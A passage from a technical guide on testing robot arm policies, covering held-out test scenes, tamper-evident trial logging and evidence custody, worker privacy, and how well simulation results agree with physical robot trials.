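Later tests suggest a narrower gain. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues found that the retrained policy beat a standard version only on changes to the fixed camera. On every other hardware change, the two versions were within two percentage points of each other. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the retrained version scored 59.2% under changes made before the trial, and a comparable version without the extra training scored 59.3%. Training on varied scenes is still worthwhile if the variations match real conditions,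 but a higher score on the kinds of variation used in training is weak evidence of general robustness.

Engineers usually guard against this by dividing the scenes into two sets before tuning begins. They may study one set as often as they like. Someone outside their team keeps the other locked and uses it only to test a version that the company is ready to release. The locked set should contain different jars, cartons and hand movements, because new random seeds for familiar objects would test little that is new.

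If a policy fails in the locked scenes and the engineers use the details to fix it, those scenes join the tuning set, and the company needs new ones. Even a bare pass or fail reveals something about the scenes if the engineers keep submitting versions until one passes, so the company should count every attempt. Scenes that exposed old failures remain useful for checking that a fault has not returned, but passing them again is not new evidence.

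RoboDojo uses a weaker form of this protection. Its main scores come from public layouts, which developers can inspect and practise on. The organisers also run each submission on hidden layouts to detect policies that do well only on the public ones.

Held-out scenes cannot correct an error in the sandbox itself. If simulated jars are too easy to grip, they will be too easy to grip in the held-out scenes as well, and a policy may learn to exploit that.

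## Recording the trials so that others can check them

The company needs a record that lets someone who was not there work out what the arm did, and that the company cannot alter unnoticed. The engineers who tuned the policy may know that the locked scenes stayed locked and that version 12 passed on its first attempt, but a customer or an inspector does not, and in a year the engineers may not remember it either.

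### What to save for each trial

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model weights | Which policy ran? |
| Software and firmware versions, with their settings | Did anything besides the policy change between trials? |
| Calibration of the cameras, joints and force sensor | What do the raw readings mean in millimetres and newtons? |
| Scene and random seed | What situation did the arm face, and can someone set it up again? |
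| Camera images and other sensor readings | What information did the policy have? |
| Commands requested, commands sent and motions measured | Did the policy, a guard or the hardware cause the movement? |
| Interventions and their triggers | Who or what stopped or corrected the arm, and when? |
| Outcome and scoring rule | Did the trial succeed, and by what definition? |
| Scorer | Who judged the trial, and did they know which policy was running? |
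| Approvals | Who allowed the trial, and within what limits? |

The *fingerprint* is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. A label such as "version 12" is weaker evidence because an engineer can replace the file and keep the name. The program that loads the weights should compute the fingerprint at the start of every trial, since the fingerprint of an archived file doesn't prove the arm ran that file.

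Calibration files are easy to forget, but Singh and colleagues point out that an otherwise complete force recording can fail to support a claim about safe contact if one is missing. For example, the sensor in the dummy hand might output 2.6 volts, which means a force of 130 newtons at 50 newtons per volt but 156 at 60. If the company's limit is 140 newtons, nobody can tell without the calibration file whether the arm passed.

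Recording the command the policy requested, the command sent to the motors and the measured motion helps to locate a fault. If the first two differ, a guard or the software between the policy and the motors changed the command. If the measured motion differs from the command sent, the likely cause is a worn joint, a heavy load or an obstacle.

When testers inject faults or search for failures, they should also save the script they used. Singh and colleagues warn that without the script, a weak attacker can go unnoticed, making the policy seem to have withstood more than it did.

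### Putting events in the right order

Each device in the cell may timestamp its readings with its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree. Suppose the arm hits the dummy hand and the impact triggers the stop relay 40 milliseconds later. The force sensor times the impact and the arm's computer times the relay. If the sensor's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead of the computer's, the log will show the relay triggering 60 milliseconds before the impact.

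| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits the hand | 12.00 s | 12.10 s |
| Stop relay opens | 12.04 s | 12.04 s |

Nothing stopped the arm until it struck the hand, so the engineers should examine the policy and the sensors that failed to detect the hand. But an investigator who trusts the log will conclude that the relay opened 60 milliseconds before the contact and that the arm coasted into the hand while braking. The engineers may then spend a month improving the brakes.

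Devices can correct such an offset by exchanging messages with a reference clock. A device sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The reference clock reads t₂ when the message arrives and t₃ when the reply leaves, and the device receives the reply at t₄ by its own clock. If both journeys take equally long, the reference clock is ahead by

[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)]/2

With times of 0, 102, 103 and 5 milliseconds, the estimated difference between the clocks is 100 milliseconds. If a message takes longer in one direction than in the other, the estimate is wrong by half the difference in travel time. The Network Time Protocol, which most computers use, relies on this calculation and typically keeps clocks on a local network within about a millisecond of each other. The Precision Time Protocol can keep them within a microsecond if the network hardware supports it. The devices have to repeat the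 exchange regularly, because a clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds in an hour.

A timestamp also has to show when the sensor took the reading. A camera image may reach the recorder 50 milliseconds after the exposure. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder for hospital transport robots that keeps the time supplied with each reading and uses its own clock only when a reading has none. Saving both times is better, because the difference shows how late each reading arrived.

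Testers can check that the recordings are aligned in time by using an event that every sensor registers. At the beginning and end of each session, the gripper could tap the dummy hand in view of the cameras. The tap should appear at the same time in the force readings, the joint readings and the video, although video at 30 frames per second can only show its timing to within 33 milliseconds. Simulated trials need a similar check because, as Singh and colleagues note, simulators running together without synchronisation can put events in the wrong order.

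### File formats and storage

Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a free set of tools that lets a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. The ROS 2 recorder saves timestamped messages from chosen topics in a recording called a *bag*. Older releases stored bags in a SQLite database by default, while newer ones use MCAP, an open file format that also works outside ROS. An MCAP file can include a description of each message type, so a reviewer can decode the data years later without the robot's original software.

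A bag contains only the messages that programs publish, so the random seed will be missing if the policy's program never publishes it. The recorder can also lose messages when the disk is too slow, so each message should carry a sequence number that makes gaps visible.

Camera images take up most of the space. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels needs three bytes per pixel, or 921,600 bytes. Two cameras at 30 frames per second produce

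921,600 × 30 × 2 ≈ 55.3 million bytes per second

which is about 199 GB an hour. By comparison, four 8-byte readings from each of seven joints, taken 1,000 times a second, add only 0.8 GB an hour.

The company can keep all the data from its planned trials. Two hundred 30-second trials last 100 minutes in total and produce about 332 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping all the data from a supervised field trial is harder because each eight-hour shift produces about 1.6 TB.

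Ordinary video compression would shrink these files greatly, but it discards detail, so the policy may act differently if an engineer later runs it on the compressed images. The company could instead keep exact copies of only the images the policy used, and compressed video of everything else. For a policy that takes two images of 224 by 224 pixels five times a second, the exact copies need about 5.4 GB an hour.

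### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records their sensor readings and internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a data recorder should hold for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes camera images, sound, motor commands, joint positions, battery level, network status and the robot's high-level decisions. When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data, as aircraft and car recorders do. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Overwriting makes sense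 for a robot in daily use, but during testing it would erase the early trials.

A draft open standard followed in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues. Social robots are robots designed to interact with people. The draft defines three types of record:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details.
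- One "data data" record states how many records the box holds and gives the times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold the readings. Each must include the robot's own time as well as the recorder's, in case the two clocks differ, and a checksum. Fields for motor commands, measured positions, camera images, sound, typed instructions and decisions are optional.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

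The draft would need major changes for the bin-sorting arm. By default, it suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels a metre in two seconds, and the 31-millisecond contact from the earlier spring model would almost certainly fall between two records. The draft also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, such as turning left because of an obstacle. This suits a robot whose programmers wrote such rules, but a VLA outputs joint movements without reasons, so the company would have nothing to enter.

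The draft's sample log also contains a timing error. A "Run" command is timestamped almost 11 seconds before the preceding record, at the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is probably a copying mistake, but in a real log it would leave investigators unsure whether the robot had permission to move.

Researchers tested the recorder by staging accidents in the RoboTIPS project, which ran from March 2019 to February 2024 (UWE Bristol, *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*). *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which a volunteer playing an elderly man lay injured on a kitchen floor while a Pepper robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. Two investigators who did not know the scenario studied the log and interviewed witnesses, whose accounts were not always reliable. The investigators correctly deduced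 the robot's role. Winfield kept the details secret so that the team could repeat the exercise with new volunteers.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another staged case. A warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton had a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. Later a box fell on the wearer. The recorder logged 12 readings once a second, and all of them dropped to zero at the time of the later accident. The investigators correctly concluded from this that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had disconnected it.

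The scuffle was harder to explain. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague. But a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in this. A quick shove could also fall between two readings taken a second apart. To catch missing sensor data, the company should have a program check before every trial that each sensor's readings are reaching the log.

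Neither exercise compared investigators who had the log with others who did not, so they don't show how much it helped. The idea has still spread, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its design patterns. In *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, Winfield (2025) describes presenting the accident work at that conference, which ended with a call for mandatory incident reporting.

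*RobAuditor* (Kenghagho K., Weibel and colleagues, 2025) argues that both people and machines should be able to understand an audit trail, and that simply using a black box would be counterproductive. Its system, designed for robots that test the sterility of medical products, organises sensor data into a history of actions and gives a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation for each action it checks. This could save a reviewer from searching through hours of joint readings. But the system also refines the history by re-enacting it in a simulated copy of the laboratory, so a company that uses such a tool should store the raw measurements separately from the inferred events.

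### Making alterations visible

The 2022 draft standard protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum. This detects accidental damage, but someone who changes a record can simply compute a new checksum. A *hash chain* makes changes harder to hide because each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A toy version of the chain starts from zero and computes each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the logged peak force in newtons and keeping the last three digits. In the example, the log's owner wants to hide a dangerous blow in trial 2.

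| Trial | Peak force | Original hash | Hash if trial 2 reads 8 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 N | 005 | 005 |
| 2 | 180 N | 335 | 163 |
| 3 | 4 N | 389 | 057 |

If the owner changes 180 to 8 but not the hashes, a reviewer who recomputes the hash for trial 2 gets 163 and finds 335 in the file. If the owner also replaces 335 with 163, the hash for trial 3 no longer matches, because it should now be 057. Any change therefore makes every later hash wrong unless the owner recomputes it.

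The owner has the whole file and can recompute every value in the chain. The chain 005, 163, 057 is consistent, and so is a chain that ends after trial 1. A reviewer who sees only the finished file cannot detect either change. Digital signatures do not solve this problem if the owner holds the signing key.

The company therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a customer, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If the outsider received 389 on Monday evening, the company cannot present a chain ending in 057 on Tuesday. With a real hash function, it also cannot find a different log that ends in the same hash. The outsider needs to store only one short code and does not have to see the trials. The company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent a hash, so it should send one after every session, or after every trial if someone is likely to dispute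 the result.

A log entry can contain the hash of a large file, such as a video, instead of the file itself, which keeps the chain small and quick to check. But the chain only protects what someone entered, so it can't show whether a force reading was correct when it was recorded.

### Trials that never reach the log

Hashes also do not reveal missing trials. Suppose the arm runs 250 trials and succeeds in 200, a rate of 80%. If the testers do not log 40 of the 50 failures, the record shows 200 successes in 210 trials, or 95%, and every hash is still valid. This can happen unintentionally, since testers may decide after a bad run that the lamp was wrong or that the trial was only practice.

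Medical researchers face a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and many countries and journals require them to register a trial before it begins. The company could do the same on a smaller scale:

1. It sends an outsider the policy's fingerprint, the scoring rule and a list of trial numbers from 1 to 200.
2. The outsider replies with a random seed, which determines the 200 scenes.
3. The testers run the trials in order and give every number an outcome, including trials that they aborted before the arm moved.
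4. The company lodges the final hash of the log.

A number without an outcome is then an obvious gap. Because the outsider chooses the seed after the company has fixed the policy, the engineers cannot tune the policy to those scenes. They could still run the scenes in secret and claim a technical fault if the results are poor. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the log with an independent record of the arm's movements, such as an operating-hours counter in the motor controller or footage from a camera that the outsider owns.

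### Who holds the record

A lodged hash can prove that a file has changed, but it cannot restore a deleted file. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal car crash, shows how much it can matter who has a copy.

In 2019, a Tesla Model S, allegedly in Autopilot mode, crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Local 10, *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*, 2025). Tesla claimed in the lawsuit that it could not find the crash data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a forensic copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" moments after the crash, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's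 *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025).

PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which also relies on the Post, reports that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data to Tesla and then marked the car's copy for deletion. This left Tesla with the only readily accessible copy of evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

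Bolado (2025), in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*, reports an expert's testimony that Tesla deleted data from the car after the crash. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In November 2026, Tesla was asking an appeals court to overturn the $243 million verdict against it, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

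The case supports the same precautions whichever account is true, because even an honest company can lose track of data that nobody else holds. Within minutes of each trial, the company should send a copy of the log to someone outside the development team. The original should stay in place until a program has confirmed that the hashes of both copies match, and the developers should not be able to delete the outside copy.

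Custody becomes most important after an injury. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that greentheonly warned the lawyers in the Tesla case against simply powering on the recovered units, which he said would suit someone who wanted to destroy evidence. Starting a computer may overwrite files or resume a deletion. If the bin-sorting arm hurts someone, the company should keep the arm's computer off, have a specialist copy its storage without writing to it, and let investigators work only on the copy. It should also keep a *chain of custody*, a list of everyone who has held the original and when, so that others can judge whether anyone had a chance to tamper with it.

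### What a complete log leaves unexplained

Even a well-kept log shows what a neural policy did but not why. It might contain an image of a gloved hand followed by a command to close the gripper. Saving the network's intermediate results too would not explain the command, because nobody can reliably interpret them.

Investigators can instead experiment on the policy by editing the glove's colour in the stored image and checking whether the command changes. If the gripper stays open when the glove is blue but closes when the glove is cardboard brown, colour affected the decision in this scene. That result would help the engineers choose new training examples, but would not rule out other influences, such as the position of the fingers.

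The log may also omit the variable that mattered. *Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, describes a fictional accident in which a care robot fails to notice that an elderly woman has fallen. The robot's log shows faulty sensor data but not what damaged the sensors. The investigators find the likely cause by interviewing a cleaner, who regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant. The company should keep maintenance notes and ask testers to write down anything unusual, because the arm's sensors would not register that somebody had cleaned the gripper pads with oil.

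### Why a replay may take a different course

A log would be easier to check if a reviewer could rerun the trial and get the same result. Playing back the video is simple, but running the policy again often produces a different movement.

Random sampling is one reason a policy may act differently when a trial is replayed. A diffusion policy starts each action from random noise, so it needs the original seed to produce the same action. Hardware can also change the result. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and a different processor or software version may combine those parts in a different order. A slight delay can also change the policy's action by causing it to use a different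 camera image.

These differences are usually tiny at first, but the closed loop can magnify them. A difference of 0.001 millimetres that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 14 millimetres after 100 steps, which is enough to miss a jar. Replaying the recorded commands on the physical arm has a similar problem, because nobody can put the jar back in exactly the same place.

A reviewer can avoid this growth by checking one step at a time. A program gives the policy each stored image, sensor reading and seed, and compares its output with the requested command in the log. Each step uses the stored inputs regardless of the policy's previous output, so errors cannot accumulate. If every output matches within a small tolerance, the reviewer has good evidence that this policy produced the logged commands. The check requires exact copies of the policy's inputs, and it cannot show how the jar would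 have moved if the policy had acted differently.

### People in the recordings

Cameras at the packing station record the worker's face, hands and pace of work, and those with microphones may also record passers-by talking. The record also includes the names of the testers, scorers and managers. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that ethical and legal concerns may lead people to resist data recording in automated vehicles, and a worker has similar reasons to object. For example, an employer could use footage from a safety test to discipline someone for working slowly.

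The best way to protect people's privacy is to record less. Trials with a dummy hand don't need a worker. In the field trial, the company can point the cameras at the tray, switch off microphones, and replace scorers' names with codes, storing the key elsewhere. It still has to record the worker's hands, because the safety claim is about how they move.

The company can blur faces in the copies it sends to outside reviewers. But the step-by-step check needs the exact images the policy received, so the company could keep the originals encrypted, give access to a few named people and log each time someone opens a file.

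Rules about how the recordings are used matter too. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues describe how aviation separates safety investigations from discipline and legal claims so that staff feel able to report problems. Because consent alone is weak protection when a worker's boss is asking for it, the company could make a similar promise about its test recordings, ideally in a written agreement with the workforce.

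The company can delete a trial's video, or destroy its decryption key, without breaking the log's hash chain if the log contains only the hash of each encrypted video. However, nobody can recheck that trial's score afterwards. The company should therefore schedule deletion for after the review and any retention period required by law, and suspend it after an injury.

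## Checking the sandbox against the physical robot

Suppose the company's log shows that the bin-sorting policy succeeded in 90% of its simulated trials. Even if every hash is valid, the company doesn't know whether the physical arm would do as well. To find out, it has to run the same policy in both settings and compare the results.

### Running the same policy in both settings

In a *paired trial*, the same policy runs once in simulation and once on the physical robot, from matched starting conditions. Both runs use the same weights, instruction, time limit and definition of success.

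In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran such a test with the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Five policies each attempted 45 layouts in simulation and on a real table. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view of the table. Four of the policies took turns in blocks so that slow changes in the room would not favour one of them. Before each physical trial, Hickok compared the camera view with a reference image. Across these 225 trials, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%.

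In SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues matched conditions more loosely. They divided each object's starting area into a grid of 25 positions and used the same ranges in simulation and on the robot. They let the exact positions differ so that their conclusions would not depend on particular arm poses. This is enough to compare success rates, but not to check whether the simulator predicts the outcome in a particular scene.

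The company should freeze the simulator's settings before the physical trials begin, because tuning a simulator on the test scenes spoils the test just as tuning a policy on them does.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the company tests N policies, and policy i has a success rate of xᵢ on the robot and yᵢ in simulation. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

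r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The *Spearman correlation*, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks. Spearman's measure penalises all swaps of neighbouring ranks equally, whether the two policies differ by one percentage point on the robot or by 50.

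*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, takes the size of the difference into account. SIMPLER, a 2024 system for evaluating robot policies in simulation, introduced it. As in the Veo tests, the testers take each policy's largest real gap to any policy that the simulator misranked against it, and average these gaps:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ (|xᵢ − xⱼ| × vᵢⱼ)

The factor vᵢⱼ is 1 if policy i does worse than policy j in simulation or on the robot but not both, and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means the simulator never ranked a policy above one that did better on the robot.

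Ranawaka and colleagues tested three policies on one of their tasks, which was to put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl.

| Policy | Robot | Simulation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | −66 |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | −36 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | −40 |

The real rates average 80 and the simulated ones about 32.7. The products of the paired deviations sum to 1,960, and the denominator of Pearson's formula is about 2,218, so r is about 0.88. Spearman's ρ is about 0.87. The MMRV is 0 because the simulator's only ranking error is separating π0 and π0.5, which tied on the robot.

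These are good scores, but the simulation suggests that π0 fails about two times in three, when it never failed on the robot. On average, the simulated rates are wrong by 47 points. (The 34% is also odd, since the protocol's 25 trials can only produce multiples of 4%.)

Correlation and MMRV cannot detect such errors. Halving every simulated rate, or subtracting 20 points from each, leaves r unchanged. MMRV stays the same under any change that preserves their order. The company should therefore also report the average difference between simulated and real rates, which shows the direction of the bias, and the average absolute difference.

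### Which policy is better?

Several studies have found that simulation ranks policies well. Ranawaka and colleagues tested three policies on each of three harder tasks and five on each of four easier ones. The average correlation was 0.911 and the average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.018. In the best case, putting a marker in a cup, three of the five policies had the same success rates in simulated and physical trials (40%, 28% and 88%). The other two succeeded in 88% and 80% of simulated trials, compared with 92% and 88% of physical ones.

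The tasks with three policies provide less evidence than their correlations suggest. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would give a correlation of 0.88 or more about 16% of the time. With five policies, this would happen about 2% of the time.

PolaRiS ranked policies reliably only after some fine-tuning in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues, who were working on a competing project, rebuilt their own tasks in PolaRiS but omitted the fine-tuning, which PolaRiS's developers consider essential. The correlations between simulated and real results ranged from −0.40 to 0.82. In one task every policy scored 0 in simulation, so no correlation could be calculated. These results support the developers' warning about fine-tuning more than they undermine PolaRiS's own results.

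Hickok's five policies ranked in exactly the same order in both settings, for a Spearman correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0.

| Policy | Simulation | Robot | Difference in points | Paired trials with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | +20 | 76% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | +13 | 64% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | +31 | 56% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | +31 | 64% |
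| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | +9 | 91% |

The top entry is a language model that writes control code and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping, so the simulator correctly ranked very different kinds of system. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one. But the bottom three policies succeeded in 11, 8 and 7 of 45 physical trials, and another 45 trials could easily change their order, so Hickok's 95% interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169.

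A company often has to choose between only two candidate policies. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulator could identify the better one, using three rebuilt scenes, two types of two-armed robot and three tasks. Each task had two policies, which made 20 physical and 80 simulated attempts per scene. The simulator picked the policy that did better on the physical robot in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, it either reversed the order or scored the two policies as tied, since the paper counts both as misses.

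Guessing by coin toss would get at least eight of the nine comparisons right only about 2% of the time. However, each task compared the same two policies in all three scenes, so the nine comparisons are not independent. The physical ranking is also uncertain. If two policies had true success rates of 60% and 50%, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in five with 20 trials per policy.

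*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* reports much weaker agreement, with Spearman correlations of 0.18 to 0.58 between the rankings of nine policies on the simulated and physical leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark. The correlation calculated from its published tables is about 0.58 for success rates and 0.18 for the furthest progress a policy made in each trial. The paper concludes that simulation performance cannot represent real-world performance.

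That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. The two leaderboards share only six tasks, so a policy may rank differently because it faced different tasks. The comparison is a good reason not to use one leaderboard to predict the other, but it is a poor test of whether a simulator can reproduce a given task.

### Why the studies disagree

A simulator can easily separate a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time, but small errors can reorder policies whose results are close together. In the RoboDojo comparison, five of the nine policies had average progress scores between 25.4% and 27.7% in simulation, and eight of the nine succeeded in fewer than 5% of physical trials.

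The same problem occurs when every policy does well in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues trained four versions of a policy to open a bin, throw a cup away and close the bin, each with a different variety of simulated objects. All four succeeded in 97% or 98% of simulated trials with the original objects. On the physical robot, they succeeded in 0%, 9%, 45% and 28% of trials. The simulated results alone would have given a company no reason to prefer the third version.

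On the six shared RoboDojo tasks, the toolkit's team found that policies generally made less progress on the robot than in simulation. The gap was large for hanging mugs, inserting tubes and classifying objects, and smaller for some policies when they stacked bowls or swept blocks. On average, the policies did better on the robot when filling a pen holder. The team attributes this pattern to the precise alignment and complex contact that the harder tasks require.

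The choice of tasks can therefore make a simulator look better than it is. Nishizawa and colleagues' simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, which prevents most failures caused by slipping. This may matter little for putting a tape or a pen in a box, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether the bin-sorting arm drops wet jars.

Hickok adjusted the appearance and physical properties of about 60 simulated objects to match the real ones. Such work can matter a lot. Another 2026 study, which Hickok cites, found a correlation of 0.90 between simulation and reality with carefully built objects and scenes, and 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

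Good agreement in one laboratory may also not carry over to another. According to Hickok, when SIMPLER was retested with five policies and new physical trials, its ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with the robot's. The company therefore cannot cite a simulator's published correlation as evidence about its own packing station.

The company may not be able to judge a simulated scene from its images alone. Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately damaged their scenes with holes in the ceiling, floating blobs and warped surfaces, then tested whether image-quality scores could identify the scenes that produce unreliable policy rankings. They did not find a generally reliable rule for accepting a scene.

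For a company that also trains in simulation, the most important difference may be where the policies were trained. Ranawaka and colleagues compared versions of π0 and π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations with versions trained on real ones, using three tasks. In the simulator, the simulation-trained version did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On the robot, the version trained on real demonstrations did better in all six, although twice by only four points.

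When π0.5 was tested on putting a marker in a drawer, the version trained in simulation succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 20% of physical ones, while the version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20% of simulated trials and 60% of physical ones. The average correlation of 0.911 comes from policies that had not trained in the simulator, so it does not rule out this kind of reversal when one of the policies has. Before the company compares two versions of its policy in simulation, it should check whether only one of them was trained there.

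### How often does it succeed?

Hickok's simulator overestimated every policy's real success by 9 to 31 points. Hickok concludes that simulated success should be read as an upper bound on real success. This held in that experiment, but it is not a general rule.

In Ranawaka and colleagues' main table, the simulated success rate was lower than the real one in 16 of 29 combinations of policy and task, higher in seven and equal in six. For example, GR00T N1.7 cleared a table in 28% of simulated trials but 8% of physical ones, while π0 stored the marker in 4% of simulated trials and 48% of physical ones. The Veo video simulator also ranked Google's policies well but predicted success rates that were too low.

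If a company assumes that simulation always overestimates performance, it might discard a good policy because it scored 34% in simulation. Assuming that simulation always underestimates performance could lead the company to release a bad policy, such as the earlier bin-opening policy that succeeded in 97% of simulated trials and none of the physical ones.

The error can be large even when the correlation is high. In Ranawaka and colleagues' four easier tasks, the average correlation was 0.92 and the simulated rates were wrong by an average of 9 points. In the three harder tasks, the average correlation was 0.90, but the average error was 36 points.

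The scoring method can even turn an underestimate of the robot's success rate into an overestimate. Ranawaka and colleagues reran the harder tasks in simulation with some early steps already complete, such as opening the drawer. The average correlation with full-task success on the robot rose from 0.90 to 0.95. But π0.5's simulated success rate on the marker task rose from 20% to 76%, compared with 60% on the robot. Starting partway through a task can help engineers find the step that causes failures, but the resulting rate does not estimate how often the whole task succeeds.

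Subtracting the average bias is not a reliable correction either. Hickok's simulated rates were too high by an average of 21 points, but subtracting 21 points from each would leave GR00T N1.7 about 10 points too high and MolmoAct2-SO101 about 12 points too low. Methods such as SureSim use paired trials to correct simulated estimates more carefully and account for the remaining uncertainty.

Predicting what happens in one scene is harder than predicting an average, because opposite errors cancel out in the average. Suppose a bin-sorting arm succeeds in 38 of 50 simulated trials and in 36 of 50 physical trials of the same scenes. The success rates differ by only four percentage points, but the arm might have succeeded only in simulation in eight scenes and only on the physical robot in six others.

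In Hickok's test, the simulated and physical outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of paired trials, depending on the policy. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest agreement, at 56%. It succeeded in 56% of simulated trials and 24% of physical ones. Unrelated outcomes with those success rates would match about 47% of the time, so its agreement was only slightly better than chance. Across all five policies, 67 of the 225 pairs disagreed, and in 57 of those the policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot.

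Even a perfect simulator would sometimes disagree with the physical arm, because a policy may succeed in one trial and fail in another from what looks like the same starting position. If the policy has a 50% chance of success in a scene, two physical trials of that scene will agree only half the time. The company can measure this variation by running some scenes twice on the arm. If two physical trials agree 75% of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect 95% agreement between the arm and the simulator.

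### Will it hurt someone?

All these comparisons measure task success or progress. Hickok's rules come closest to a safety measure, because in the three tasks that involve placing or moving an object, the trial fails if the arm pushes any other object more than an inch. But a policy can follow this rule and still hit a person's hand hard. A simulator that correctly ranks policies by how often they sort jars might misrank them by how hard they hit someone.

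Agreement between the simulator and the physical robot can also hide a hazard that both tests leave out. GPT-6.1 Sol takes time to decide what to do next. Hickok paused the simulator and kept the physical arm still while the model computed, and counted only the time in which the arm could move. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the hazard of delayed decisions from both tests. On the robot, a typical run with GPT-6.1 Sol took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

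To support a claim about contact, the company needs paired trials in which the arm touches the dummy hand. Trials without contact would agree perfectly but wouldn't test the simulated force. The testers could use a script to drive the arm into the padded dummy at low speed, first in simulation and then in the guarded cell, and compare the peak forces.

For a hit at 0.5 m/s and a hand stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the earlier spring model gives a peak force of 100 newtons. Suppose the sensor in the dummy measures 150. The engineers can match this by raising the simulated stiffness to 22,500, but they then need to check the new value in a test they didn't use to choose it. At 0.25 m/s, the corrected model predicts 75 newtons. If the sensor measures 110, the model is still wrong, perhaps because the padding does not behave like a simple spring.

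The testers should make similar comparisons for the shortest distance between arm and hand, the arm's reaction time and its stopping distance. Even good agreement would show only that the simulator reproduces contact with the dummy, not with a human hand.

### Choosing in simulation and measuring on the robot

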